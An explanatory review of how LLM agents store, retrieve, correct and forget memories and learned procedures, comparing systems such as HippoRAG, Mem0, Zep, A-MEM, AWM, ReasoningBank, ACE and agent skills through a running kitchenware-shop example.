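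Designers can change the weights. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) adapts the score for coding agents with weights of 3 for relevance, 2 for importance and 0.5 for recency. B would still score higher with those weights, but only by 3.94 to 3.73. If the importance weight were 1 instead of 2, A would score higher. The right weights depend on the job. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) notes, however, that the original scheme, with every weight at 1, works well enough that most retrieval-based memories still use it.

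### Where similarity fails

Setting the other weights to zero would put A first, but ranking by relevance alone has weaknesses too. The program usually computes a record's embedding when it saves the record, before anyone has asked a question. The embedding is a single list of numbers that represents the whole text, and it tends to capture the topic better than the details that matter in a particular case.

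Negation is one such detail. "The dish was cracked when it arrived" and "The dish was not cracked when it arrived" are about the same thing and use almost the same words, so their embeddings are likely to be close, but only the first supports a refund. The order of events is another such detail. A customer who baked a pie and then noticed a crack has a different claim from one who noticed the crack first and baked the pie anyway.

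Facts also change. If the shop used to allow 14 days for reporting damage and now allows 30, both versions match a question about the deadline equally well. Du reports that agents routinely retrieve plausible but outdated records.

Sometimes no single record contains the answer. To decide whether it can safely send another casserole dish, the agent needs to know which box the dish ships in and when the warehouse will stop using that box. The second fact is in an email that doesn't mention casserole dishes.

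Records with similar wording can also describe different problems. "Casserole dish cracked, customer wants refund" fits both a dish that broke in the post and one that broke in the oven after six months, but the courier is at fault only in the first case. If a new complaint is about a dish that broke in the post, a record of a mug chipped in the same kind of flimsy box may be a more useful precedent than the oven case, even though it shares fewer words with the complaint.

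Finally, the customer's message may be a poor search query. In Du's example, a user asks "Why did that crash?" The agent needs the crash log from two sessions ago, but the stored sentence most similar to the question is probably another question.

### Keywords, reranking and time filters

One remedy is to search by keyword as well as by meaning. The standard keyword method, BM25, scores a record by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. It is good at finding an exact order number or product code, which embeddings can confuse with similar ones. But it can't match "pot came broken" with "casserole dish arrived cracked", because they have no words in common.

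Yuan and colleagues tested keyword search, embedding search and a combination of the two. The combined search collected up to ten candidates from each method, and a second model chose the best five. Averaged over the three ways of storing conversations, accuracy was 57% with keywords alone, 73% with embeddings alone and 77% with the combination. They conclude that the search method matters more than the form of the records. Their figures only partly support this, because most of the gap between search methods comes from keyword search performing poorly on its own. Switching from embeddings alone to the combination raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points, less than the 8-point difference between raw excerpts and summaries.

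The second model in that test does what is called reranking. A fast search finds a few candidates, then a slower model processes each one together with the query and puts them in order. Processing both texts together lets it detect a "not" or distinguish an oven from a delivery van, but it can only choose among the candidates it receives.

In tests by Li and colleagues, the embedding search returned a reusable past case in its top five for 98% of tasks, but its first choice was reusable for only about 82%. After reranking, the first choice was reusable for 95%. The agent completed 56% of tasks using the search's first choice and 62% after reranking, close to the 64% it completed when it was always given a reusable case if there was one.

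Time filters remove records before the ranking starts. If the owner asks what the agent told the March customer before the second parcel arrived on 10 March, the program can keep only that customer's records from before that date. The recency score wouldn't help, because it favours newer records whatever the question. A filter needs an accurate time field, and sometimes two, because the agent may learn on 12 March about something that happened on 3 March. To determine which of two return policies applies, the records must also show when each took effect.

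### Following links between records

A time filter still treats each record separately. *HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can connect records. The idea comes from a theory that the hippocampus acts as an index, recording which pieces of a memory stored elsewhere belong together.

When HippoRAG saves a text, a language model extracts facts from it as triples, such as (casserole dish, ships in, old box). Each noun phrase becomes a node in a graph, and each relation becomes a link between two nodes. HippoRAG also links phrases whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.8, so it can connect "casserole dish" to "casserole pot".

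To answer a query, the model picks out the names in it, and the program finds the closest node for each. It then runs Personalized PageRank, a variant of the method that Google first used to rank web pages. The method imagines a walker who starts at the query's nodes and follows links at random, but who at each step has a 50% chance of jumping back to the start. A node's score is the share of time the walker spends there:

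$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\,s + \tfrac{1}{2}\,Wp$$

In this equation, *p* holds the scores, *s* gives the starting nodes and *W* moves the walker from each node to one of its neighbours.

Suppose the query is "Can we safely send another casserole dish?" and the graph has three nodes in a row: casserole dish, old box, 3 May. A product record links the dish to the old box, and the warehouse's email links the old box to 3 May. Starting from the dish, the walker spends 7/12 of the time there, 4/12 at the old box and 1/12 at 3 May. HippoRAG adds up the scores of the phrases in each text, which gives the product record 11/12 and the email 5/12. A text with no path to the dish would get 0. The email ranks second even though it never mentions the dish.

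Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tested HippoRAG on questions that require several Wikipedia passages. On one set, 2WikiMultiHopQA, its top five results contained 89% of the needed passages, compared with 68% for a strong embedding search. The results were close on the other two sets, at 52% against 49% on MuSiQue and 78% against 79% on HotpotQA. They attribute the large gain partly to the first set's focus on named entities, which suits a graph of names. HippoRAG also depends on the model that extracts the triples, because the walk can't follow a link that the model missed. *From RAG to Memory* (2025) describes a successor in which whole passages can also serve as starting points and a language model discards irrelevant triples before the walk begins.

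Graphs of an agent's own actions show a similar pattern. Wang, Ju and colleagues linked events when a file name, web address or other identifier from one tool's output reappeared in a later tool call. The links raised the share of complete results by 4.6 points overall. The gain was 11.8 points for questions that needed separate facts from several events, but only 0.2 for questions about a single event. Linking phrases merely because they occurred together gave no comparable benefit. For the shop, this suggests linking records that share an order number or a box type before paying a model to map every noun in the log.

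A program can also learn from examples which texts belong together. According to *Association Is Not Similarity* (2026), this improves retrieval within the collection used for training but doesn't transfer to new ones. A shop would have to train the program on its own records, and a new shop has few.

### Search directed by the agent

The agent can also run several searches, using the results of each to choose the next. In *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent playing Minecraft first searches an index for relevant episodes, such as those from around the time an action failed. Each result briefly describes what the agent did and what happened, with references to the stored images. The agent then opens only the images it needs, and keeps its question with the answer as a record of why it looked.

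Searching repeatedly finds more of the needed passages. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tested an earlier method, IRCoT, in which a model alternates between searching and reasoning. With embedding search, IRCoT raised the share of needed passages found on 2WikiMultiHopQA from 68% to 74%, and with HippoRAG as the search tool, the share was 94%. But each round adds time and cost. A single HippoRAG search was at least ten times cheaper and at least six times faster than the repeated searches.

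An agent can avoid some of that work by searching only when it needs to. MementoGUI's agent searches its past episodes at the start of a task, then again only when a controller that monitors its working memory triggers another search. A separate selector then discards results that don't fit the current screen.

With search tools, the shop's agent could answer the question about the casserole dish without a graph. It would search for the dish, open the product record, see the type of box and search for that. But it has to recognise that the box matters and keep searching after the first useful result. MemGPT often stopped before reading all its search results. An agent that does the same here will refund the April customer and send the next customer another dish in the same type of box.

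## How do agents store facts, correct them and forget them?

Many memory systems extract facts from each conversation and save them as separate records, so that an agent that needs a customer's address doesn't have to search a year of old cases. These records form the agent's semantic memory. Extraction can reduce accuracy somewhat, as Yuan and colleagues found, but separate records are easier to correct. When a customer moves, the agent can update a single address record, but if the address appears only in thirty old emails, all thirty will still contain the old address.

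Suppose Joan, a regular customer of the kitchenware shop, tells the agent on 3 February that she lives in Leeds. She moves to York on 1 March but doesn't mention it until 20 March. On 10 March the shop sends her a frying pan, and in April she asks where it went. It went to Leeds, the only address the shop had at the time. Whether the agent can tell her that depends on what it did with the old address on 20 March.

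### Adding, updating and deleting

Mem0 is a memory system that developers can connect to their agents. Its original design, described in *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), handles each exchange in two phases. In the extraction phase, a model receives the customer's message, the agent's reply, a summary of the conversation and the ten messages before the exchange. It extracts facts only from the new exchange, but it may need the earlier text to interpret them. If Joan writes "I moved there on 1 March", the model has to work out from the earlier text that "there" means York.

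In the update phase, the program takes each extracted fact and retrieves the ten stored facts with the most similar embeddings. The model then chooses one of four operations:

| Operation | When the model should choose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ADD | The store holds nothing equivalent | "Joan wants to exchange a grater" |
| UPDATE | The new fact adds detail to a stored one | "Joan has a hob" becomes "Joan has an induction hob" |
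| DELETE | The new fact contradicts a stored one | "Joan lives in Leeds" goes when she moves |
| NOOP | The store needs no change | Joan mentions York again |

After Joan's move, the store no longer links her to Leeds. The agent can still send her next delivery to the right address, but it can't explain why the last one went to Leeds.

A mistaken deletion is worse, because the store keeps no trace of the deleted fact. Suppose Joan had never moved, and had written "Please send this one to York" because the pan was a present for her daughter. A model that mistook this for a change of address would delete her correct address. The program can also keep a fact it should delete, because it compares each new fact with only ten stored ones and can miss a contradiction with another.

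Chhikara and colleagues also built a version that stores facts as a graph of triples, such as (Joan, lives in, Leeds). When a new triple conflicts with an old one, this version marks the old one invalid but keeps it, so the agent can still answer questions about the past.

### Why Mem0 stopped overwriting

In April 2026, Mem0 stopped automatically updating and deleting stored facts. According to its *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), comparing new facts with old ones was slow, and the changes sometimes destroyed information that mattered later. In the current version, a single model call extracts the facts, and the program saves each one as a new record unless it is a duplicate. It would keep both "Joan lives in Leeds" and "Joan lives in York". The program also links records that mention the same person, place or thing, and its search combines these links with keywords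 and embeddings.

The system now keeps both addresses and deals with the conflict when the agent searches. By then the agent knows the question, and for some questions Leeds is the right answer. Mem0's *Platform*, a guide for developers moving to the new version, says the search ranks current information higher. It also warns that the number of records will keep growing, and suggests expiry dates or periodic clean-ups for anyone with a storage limit.

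This arrangement depends on the search returning the right records. If it returns only "Joan lives in Leeds", the agent can't tell from that record that a newer one exists. Mem0 reports much higher overall scores for the new version, but it also changed the search, so the scores don't show how much of the gain came from keeping old facts. In the company's own test on histories of a million tokens, the system scored 35.7 on questions about contradictions, the lowest of ten question types, compared with 64.1 overall.

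The redesign also gives the agent's own statements, such as "I've booked your flight for March 3", the same weight as the user's. The old version often ignored them. The shop's agent can now remember that it promised Joan a refund. But if it told her by mistake that the refund had already gone through, it would store that claim too, and it would need the record's provenance to know that the claim was its own.

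### Two kinds of time

Zep, another memory service, keeps old facts and gives them end dates. It builds a graph from conversations (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025, *Zep*) and stores every message word for word. A model reads each new message along with the previous four and extracts entities, such as people and places, and the facts that connect them. Before adding an entity, the program searches for existing ones with similar names or descriptions. The model then decides whether, for example, "Joan" and "J. Whitaker" are the same person. Each fact keeps a link to the messages it came from, so the shop can check what Joan actually wrote.

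Each fact also has four date fields. Two describe the world, namely when the fact became true and when it stopped being true. The other two describe the system, namely when it learned the fact and when it learned that the fact no longer held. After Joan's message of 20 March, the records look like this:

| Fact | True from | True until | Learned on | Learned of its end on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan lives in Leeds | Unknown | 1 March | 3 February | 20 March |
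| Joan lives in York | 1 March | – | 20 March | – |

To produce the first row, a model compares the York fact with related facts and judges that it contradicts the Leeds one. The program then closes the old fact by setting its end date to the new one's start date:

$$t_{\text{invalid}}(\text{Leeds}) \leftarrow t_{\text{valid}}(\text{York})$$

With both kinds of time on record, a program can look up where Joan lived on a day *d*, using the first condition below, or where the shop believed on that day that she lived, using the second. In both conditions, an empty field sets no limit.

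$$t_{\text{valid}} \le d < t_{\text{invalid}}$$

$$t'_{\text{created}} \le d < t'_{\text{expired}}$$

For 10 March, the first condition gives York, because Joan had moved nine days earlier. The second gives Leeds, because the shop wouldn't hear about the move for another ten days. Together they explain what happened to the pan. The other designs can answer only some of the same questions:

| Question | Overwriting | Appending, with the date of saving | Two-time records |
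|---|---|---|---|
| Where should the next order go? | York | York, if the search returns the newer record | York |
| Where did the shop think Joan lived on 10 March? | York, which is wrong | Leeds, if the search returns the older record | Leeds |
| Where did Joan live on 10 March? | York, by luck | Leeds, which is wrong, unless the newer record mentions the moving date | York |

A careful shop would also save the delivery address with every order, and the agent should look there first. Two-time records are more useful for facts that no order form captures. For example, the agent might refuse a claim because its records still gave customers 14 days to report damage, when the limit had risen to 30 the week before. To work out what went wrong, the shop needs to know both when the limit changed and when the agent's records were updated.

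The dates are accurate only if the model interprets the message correctly. Rasmussen and colleagues have the model convert phrases such as "two weeks ago" into dates, using the date the user sent the message. Zep makes both real-world dates optional, which is sensible because many people would write only "I've moved to York". A program that used the date of the message instead would record Joan as living in Leeds until 20 March, even if she had moved earlier.

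When two facts conflict, Zep also gives priority to the one that arrived later, regardless of who supplied it. This suits a customer who reports her own move, but if Joan's brother wrongly tells the agent that she has gone back to Leeds, his claim closes the correct York record. Zep keeps the closed record, with its link to Joan's own message, so a member of staff can restore it.

*Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) raises a different objection, that Zep stores time but ignores it when retrieving. The search that Rasmussen and colleagues describe does select facts by meaning, keywords and links in the graph, without using their dates. But it adds each fact's date range to the text the model receives. A model that retrieves only the Leeds fact can therefore tell that it stopped being true on 1 March, which a model using plain appended records could not. Zep now also advertises queries about a chosen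 moment in the past.

### Notes that revise one another

Joan's move affects other stored information besides her address. Suppose she once asked the shop to leave parcels with the neighbour at number 12. That instruction is now useless because the neighbour is in Leeds, but a model checking for contradictions may keep it, since it doesn't contradict "Joan lives in York".

*A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) is better able to catch this because it reviews related notes whenever it adds a new one. Its design is based on the Zettelkasten, a filing method in which each card holds one idea and refers to related cards. Each note in A-MEM has seven parts: the original text, its time, keywords, tags, a short description of the context, an embedding, and links to other notes. A model writes the keywords, tags and description, and the program computes the embedding from these and the original text.

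When a new note arrives, the program finds the existing notes with the most similar embeddings. A model then decides which of these to link to the new note, and whether to revise their keywords, tags and descriptions. (Xu and colleagues present linking and revision as separate steps, but according to *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the released code does both in one model call.) For example, the model might change the Leeds note's description from "Joan's home address" to "Joan's address before she moved to York". If the note about the neighbour is among the most similar, the model might add "applies to the old address" to it.

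When A-MEM revises a note, it keeps the original text but replaces the old description without saving a history. It also has no field for when a fact stopped being true. If the model mistook the daughter's present for a move, it could wrongly label several notes as out of date at once, and later revisions would start from those labels. Someone would have to reread the original messages to find the mistake.

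### Expiry dates and forgetting curves

Mem0's original design, Zep and A-MEM all change old facts in response to new ones. Forgetting hides, demotes or removes a record even if no new fact contradicts it. The simplest method is an expiry date. Mem0 lets developers set one for each record, and according to Mem0's *Memory Expiration*, searches skip the record after that date but it stays in storage. By default, records never expire.

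Expiry dates suit facts that nobody will ask about again, such as a discount code that has run out. For a fact that will still matter to questions about the past, an end date like Zep's works better, because the agent can find the fact and also tell that it has ended. The warehouse's note "Old boxes used until 3 May" is an example. With an expiry date of 3 May, it would disappear from searches on 4 May, when the agent no longer needs it to decide whether a replacement will arrive safely. But in June a customer might report a dish that arrived cracked in April, and the note would explain the damage. The agent would then find it only if the shop also searched expired records.

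Other methods estimate what to forget from how often the agent uses a record. MemoryBank, an early memory system for chatbots that act as companions, takes its inspiration from the forgetting curve of Hermann Ebbinghaus, the psychologist who measured how quickly people forget. Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, model the curve with a simple exponential:

$$R = e^{-t/S}$$

Here *R* is retention, *t* is the time since the chatbot last recalled the record, and *S* is the record's strength. Strength starts at 1. Each recall adds 1 to *S* and resets *t* to 0, so a record that the chatbot recalls often fades more slowly. Zhong and colleagues don't specify a unit of time. Measured in days, retention would fall like this:

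| Times recalled | Strength *S* | *R* after 1 day | *R* after 3 days | *R* after 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.37 |

If a program deleted every record whose retention fell below 0.1, a record that had never been recalled would last 2.3 days. A record would need a strength of 159, or 158 earlier recalls, to last a year between uses. Measuring time in weeks instead of days would make every record last seven times longer, so the choice of unit matters as much as the formula. Zhong and colleagues call their model "exploratory and highly simplified". They wanted it to make a companion seem more natural, but a shop has no reason to want an agent that forgets as people do.

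Mem0 offers a milder version, which it introduced in May 2026 and leaves off by default. According to Mem0's *Memory Decay*, the search deletes nothing but multiplies each record's score by a factor between 0.3, for a record that has gone unused for many months, and 1.5, for one that the agent has just used. Decay can still outweigh relevance, although Mem0 considers the range too narrow for that. A long-unused record with a score of 0.9 drops to 0.27, while a barely relevant one with a score of 0.2 rises to 0.30 if the agent has just retrieved it. The published evidence for the feature is slight. Mem0's *Agent Memory Staleness* reports that it moved the correct record to first place in three of four test cases.

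### Is age a good guide to usefulness?

Suppose Joan mentions once that she is allergic to nickel, which many stainless-steel pans contain. Two years later, she asks the agent to recommend a pan. Her allergy is the most important thing the shop knows about her, but the fact is old and the agent has never used it, so any rule based on age or use would rank it near the bottom or delete it. Du calls fixed rules, such as deleting everything older than a set number of days, predictable and easy to debug but "blind to context". Mem0 also acknowledges the problem and plans to let developers give more weight to categories such as health, so that the agent doesn't forget such facts as it would passing remarks.

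Age does matter for some facts. "The parcel is on the van" is useless by the next day, whereas an address usually lasts for years and a date of birth never changes. The trouble with MemoryBank's formula is that it treats them all alike and restarts the clock at each recall, even though using an address doesn't make it any more likely to be correct. The same curve would suit facts better if *S* were the time that facts of that kind usually last, and *t* the time since somebody last confirmed this one. If customers keep an address for eight years on average, and are equally likely to move at any time, the chance that an address is still right two years after the customer confirmed it is

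$$e^{-2/8} \approx 0.78$$

This would be a reason to check the address, not to delete it, because it is still probably right.

Errors in ranking clutter, such as old thanks and repeated confirmations, do little harm. The agent may read a few useless lines, or the program may delete one that nobody needs. A valuable fact that has gone out of date unnoticed is much harder to deal with. Suppose Joan moves again in July, from York to Hull, and doesn't tell the shop. The York record still matches every question about her address, the agent uses it often, and it came from Joan herself, so by all the usual criteria it is worth keeping. Mem0, Zep and A-MEM can't correct it either, because no new message has arrived to contradict or revise it.

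Du notes that outdated information can be worse than none. If the agent had no address for Joan, it would ask her for one, but with the York address on file, it sends the parcel to the wrong city. Deleting old addresses would prevent this, but the agent would then have to ask every customer who hasn't moved for the same address again.

A simpler solution is to store the date on which the customer last confirmed the address and ask again only when a mistake would be expensive. If there is a 22% chance that the address is wrong and the shop loses any parcel it misdirects, the expected loss is £66 on a £300 order, which justifies a short question, but less than £2 on an £8 peeler. Like the rule that staff handle claims over £200, this check belongs in the shop's software, because agents don't always act on a correct record. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence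 an LLM Agent?*, found that a model working without step-by-step reasoning handled 55% of multi-step projects correctly when it had an accurate checklist. It handled 98% correctly when the checklist was replaced by software that showed it what each request required and blocked actions that broke the rules.

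## How do agents store what they have learned about how to act?

An agent that knows Joan's correct address still needs to know what to do when a parcel arrives damaged. Suppose that in May a customer reports a chipped teapot nine days after delivery. The shop gives customers 30 days to report damage, so the agent refunds her £40 and then tries to claim the money back from the courier. The courier refuses because it only accepts claims filed within seven days of delivery. The agent could store this as an episode and retrieve it next time, but updating its returns procedure would help with every later claim, even if a search didn't find the episode.

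The agent might save what it has learned as a written lesson, as a workflow (a list of steps with blanks for the details) or as code:

| Form | What the agent might save |
|---|---|
| Lesson | "After a damage report, contact the courier quickly or it may refuse to pay." |
| Workflow | Open order {order-number}. Save the customer's photos. Open the courier's claim form. Enter {tracking-number} and {amount}. Attach the photos and submit. |
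| Code | The function below |

```python
def claim_from_courier(order, photos, today):
    if (today - order.delivered).days > 7:
        return "Too late to claim"
    return courier.submit(order.tracking_number, order.price, photos)
```

Of these, only the code keeps the seven-day condition. In the lesson, "seven days" has become "quickly". The workflow comes from earlier claims that the courier paid, all of which were made in time, so none of its steps involves a deadline. A more careful model could write the number into the lesson or the workflow, but the agent would still have to read it and count the days correctly, whereas the function counts them every time it runs.

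That precision makes code harder to reuse. The function won't work for a courier with a different claim form, and if this courier extends its limit to ten days, the function will reject valid claims until somebody notices. The shop's owner may also be unable to read the code. Anyone can read a lesson, and a general one, such as "check the courier's deadline first", would help with any courier. The workflow is readable like a lesson, but like the code it is exact and suits only one form.

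### From single lessons to workflows

Two systems from 2023 were early examples of storing what an agent learns, one as written lessons and the other as code. Reflexion has a model write a reflection on a failed attempt, then gives it that text for the next attempt. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) criticises this and similar methods for preparing text for a single interaction, so that knowledge doesn't build up over time. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, builds a lasting library of skills. It sets itself tasks, uses feedback from the game to fix its programs, and saves the ones that pass its tests.

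*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes AWM, a method that builds a collection of workflows. After each task on a website, a model judges whether the agent succeeded. If so, a model picks out routines that other tasks are likely to need and replaces specific details with placeholders. For example, if the agent ordered dry cat food, the model would save the steps for finding a product and write "{product-name}" in place of the cat food. Each step includes a description of the page, the reasoning behind the action and the action itself. The program adds the workflow to the agent's prompt for later tasks on the same website.

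The placeholders help keep agents from reusing outdated values, a problem that Li and colleagues found with whole trajectories. Short routines can also become parts of longer ones. After learning to find a place by name on a map site, the agent extended those steps into a workflow for finding the place's zip code.

Wang and colleagues tested AWM on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on five websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. GPT-4 completed 35.5% of the tasks with AWM, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier system that had no human-written guidance for those sites. That system also used each page's underlying code, and completed 15.0% when it had only the text outline that AWM used.

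Many WebArena tasks are variations on a shared template, so workflows are easy to reuse. On a smaller set with one task per template, AWM's lead over the like-for-like baseline shrank from 20.5 points to 12.7. It's also unclear how much rewriting the workflows helped. A version that kept one copy of each distinct sequence of actions completed 35.6% of the WebArena tasks, as many as the full method. On Mind2Web, another set of web tasks, the rewritten workflows did slightly better, with 45.1% of steps correct compared with 43.4%.

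Writing the actions as sentences instead of commands made little difference either. This isn't surprising, because in both cases the agent reads the steps and then decides what to do. Wang and colleagues also tried turning workflows into functions that the agent could each run as a single action. The agent used them in only 18.5% of tasks, and the share of correct steps rose by 1.3 percentage points.

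Such a function can fail when a website responds unexpectedly. For example, a function for booking flights types "New York" and moves on to the next field, but the website may show a list of nearby airports. The function doesn't check the page between steps, so it can't choose one. The courier's claim form could cause the same problem if a new question were added to it about which item in a parcel had broken.

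### A cheat sheet that the model rewrites

AWM adds workflows but doesn't go back to improve them. Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, have a model revise its notes after every problem:

$$\tilde{y}_i = \text{Gen}(x_i, M_i)$$

$$M_{i+1} = \text{Cur}(M_i, x_i, \tilde{y}_i)$$

The generator, Gen, uses the current notes *M* to answer question *x*. The curator, Cur, then rewrites the notes based on the answer *ỹ*. Both can be the same model with different prompts. Unlike Du's update function, the curator receives no signal of success or failure, so it has to judge whether the answer was right before saving the method behind it. A second version of the system retrieves the three most similar earlier questions and their answers, and updates the notes before answering.

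The largest gain was on Game of 24, a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of the puzzles with an ordinary prompt, 19% with the system's instructions but an empty cheat sheet, and 99% with the full system. The 99% came from one program that solves every puzzle of this kind by trying all the combinations, which GPT-4o wrote early in the run, saved and reused. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic by hand and improved only from 12% to 14%.

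Other results were more modest. On the 30 questions of a 2024 mathematics exam, Claude's accuracy rose from 23% to 50%, but it reached 37% with an empty cheat sheet, so about half of the gain came from better instructions. On engineering questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 53% to 44% when it used the version that doesn't retrieve earlier questions. Smaller models benefited less consistently. According to Suzgun and colleagues, they produce too few correct solutions, so their notes fill up with flawed ones.

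### Learning from failures

AWM would save nothing from the teapot case, because it learns only from successes. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns from failures as well. After each task, a model judges whether the agent succeeded, then extracts strategies from a success or warnings from a failure. It saves each as an item with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice. For a new task, the program uses embeddings to find similar past tasks and adds their items to the agent's instructions.

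The teapot case might produce an item called "Check time limits before claiming", with advice to look up the courier's deadline as soon as a customer reports damage. The advice would also help with claims to a supplier or an insurer. But items are meant to omit low-level details so that they apply more widely, and the number seven could easily be left out.

Ouyang and colleagues tested their system on WebArena without the map tasks, and ran AWM for comparison. The table shows the share of tasks completed:

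| Model | No memory | AWM | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

With newer models, AWM's gains were much smaller than with GPT-4, and Claude did slightly worse with it than without it. Newer models may already know most of the routines that AWM saves. However, the comparison leaves out the map site, where AWM had helped a great deal, and it comes from researchers proposing a rival method. ReasoningBank also helped agents fix problems in software projects, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 34.2% to 38.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 54.0% to 57.4%.

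Learning from failures accounted for part of the benefit. On the shopping site, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 39.0% of tasks without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes, and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. Adding failures to AWM lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%, presumably because workflows are meant to be followed and have no obvious way to mark a sequence of steps as a mistake.

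The model that judged success was right only 73% of the time, but when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges of varying accuracy, results hardly changed between 70% and 90%. That is encouraging for a shop, which will often be unsure whether it handled a case well. The researchers also had the agent attempt each task five times and compare the attempts before writing its lessons. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall score from 48.8% to 51.8%, but a shop can't handle the same customer's complaint five times.

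### Editing one entry at a time

ReasoningBank only adds new items to old ones. Dynamic Cheatsheet can improve old notes, but it must rewrite the whole sheet each time, and models sometimes replace parts of it with a remark such as "Previous content [...] preserved". *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) reports a run in which a single rewrite cut the notes from 18,282 tokens to 122. Accuracy dropped from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent achieved with no notes.

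Their system, ACE, avoids full rewrites by keeping the notes as a list of separate entries. It divides the work among three roles, which one model can perform with different prompts:

1. The generator attempts the task and marks which entries helped or misled it.
2. The reflector examines the attempt and its result, and works out what to learn from them.
3. The curator turns those lessons into a few short entries.

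Ordinary code, with no model involved, then adds the entries to the list. Each has a number and a count of how often the generator marked it helpful or harmful. The program also compares embeddings to remove entries that repeat one another. In the shop, entry 17 might be "The courier rejects claims filed more than seven days after delivery", marked helpful four times. Adding an eighteenth entry wouldn't change those words, though the removal of duplicates could still delete them in favour of a vaguer entry. (Several of the methods in this section can still get worse after many updates.)

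Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld, where agents write code to carry out tasks in simulated everyday apps such as email. DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4 without notes. After using ACE to build up notes on training tasks with known answers, it scored 59.4 on new tasks. When it built the notes without the answers, it scored 57.2. GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites the agent's prompt, reached 46.4.

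ACE can also learn during the test itself, by updating its notes after each task. Its best score this way was 59.5, with a round of training beforehand. Without that training it scored 56.1, which is the fairer comparison with Dynamic Cheatsheet's 51.9. The separate reflector mattered less than the three-part design might suggest. ACE still scored 55.1 when Zhang and colleagues removed the reflector and let the system go through the training tasks only once, so most of the improvement came from building up a detailed list.

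ACE depends heavily on feedback. On AppWorld, the agent can tell whether its code ran. In a test of labelling terms in financial documents, it had no such signal unless it received the correct answers. Updating its notes during that test raised accuracy from 70.7% to 76.7% with the answers, but lowered it to 67.3% without them. An agent gets clear feedback when a courier rejects a claim, but none when a customer accepts a refund and never orders again, so it may record that case as a success.

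Zhang and colleagues argue that models, unlike people, do better with long, detailed notes than with concise ones, because they can pick out what is relevant for themselves. They accept that this isn't true of every task, since Game of 24 needs only one rule. In *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), an agent revises the method of writing notes as well as the notes. The notes ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task, and the system needed 4.8 times fewer practice attempts than ACE to reach a higher training accuracy.

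### Skills as folders

A shop that wants readable advice and a deadline that the agent can't miscount doesn't have to choose between text and code. An agent skill is a folder that can hold both. Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, define a skill as

$$s = (A, I, C, T, \pi, E)$$

*A* is the condition for using the skill, *I* the instructions, *C* the limits on when it applies, *T* the tools it needs, π the order and logic of its steps, and *E* the result it should produce. For a courier claim, *A* would be a report of damage, and *C* would include the seven-day condition.

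The folder contains a text file called SKILL.md and, if needed, scripts, reference documents and templates. SKILL.md begins with a name and a short description, followed by the instructions. The agent first sees only the names and descriptions of its skills. When one matches the task, it reads the full instructions, and it runs a script or opens a reference document only if it needs to. As with Claude Code's topic files, a badly described skill may go unused, so "Use when a customer reports that an item arrived damaged" is a much better description than "Courier matters".

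The shop's skill could include written instructions for judging a photo and what to tell the customer, along with a script that checks the deadline and files the claim. Staff could read and correct the instructions, and copy the folder to another agent, even one that uses a different model. They would need to inspect any skill they got from elsewhere, because a malicious one could contain harmful instructions or code.

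Agents can also write such folders for themselves. In *SimSkill* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent practised with a traffic simulator for about 80 hours over five days. One part of the system proposed tasks, another attempted them, and a third checked the results and sent failed attempts back for correction. The agent then turned what it had learned into 150 skills and 153 pages of facts, and kept a full record of each attempt so people could trace where a skill came from.

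Liu and colleagues then tested three models on two sets of 40 new tasks. The largest improvement was 25 percentage points, or ten more tasks out of 40. Both the skills and the pages of facts contributed. But memory didn't help every model, and it didn't always reduce cost.

The set-up suits self-written skills unusually well because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a good traffic simulation is hard to build but much easier to check, for example by confirming that it runs and produces the required output. The shop, by contrast, cannot practise on simulated customers, and it may take weeks to find out that a new procedure was a bad idea.

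Other systems differ in how strictly they check a skill before saving it. According to Badhe and colleagues, some run tests, others rely on a model's judgement, and at least one does no check. SkillOpt, another system from 2026, keeps a change to a skill only if it improves results on tasks set aside for testing. A shop could similarly try a revised procedure on old cases whose outcomes it knows.

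### Should procedures have an explicit structure?

The instructions in a skill are still free text, so the model has to work out which steps depend on which. Liu and colleagues defend free text because people and different models can read, criticise and combine it, and because they expect general methods to outperform systems that rely on structure designed by hand for each field.

Leung, Shen and Ye (2026), in *Procedural Memory for Language Agents*, argue that agents often know the relevant facts but carry out steps in the wrong order or forget what a step requires. They propose storing procedures as a graph in which each node is a goal and each link shows what has to come first. To make a diamond axe in Minecraft, for example, a player needs diamonds and sticks. Mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, which requires iron ingots, which require ore, a furnace and fuel.

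A model builds the graph from written documentation. For a new task, the program retrieves the relevant part and gives it to the agent as text. It can also check each proposed action against the graph and block any that comes too early. If a step fails because something is missing, the agent can look up how to get it without replanning the whole task.

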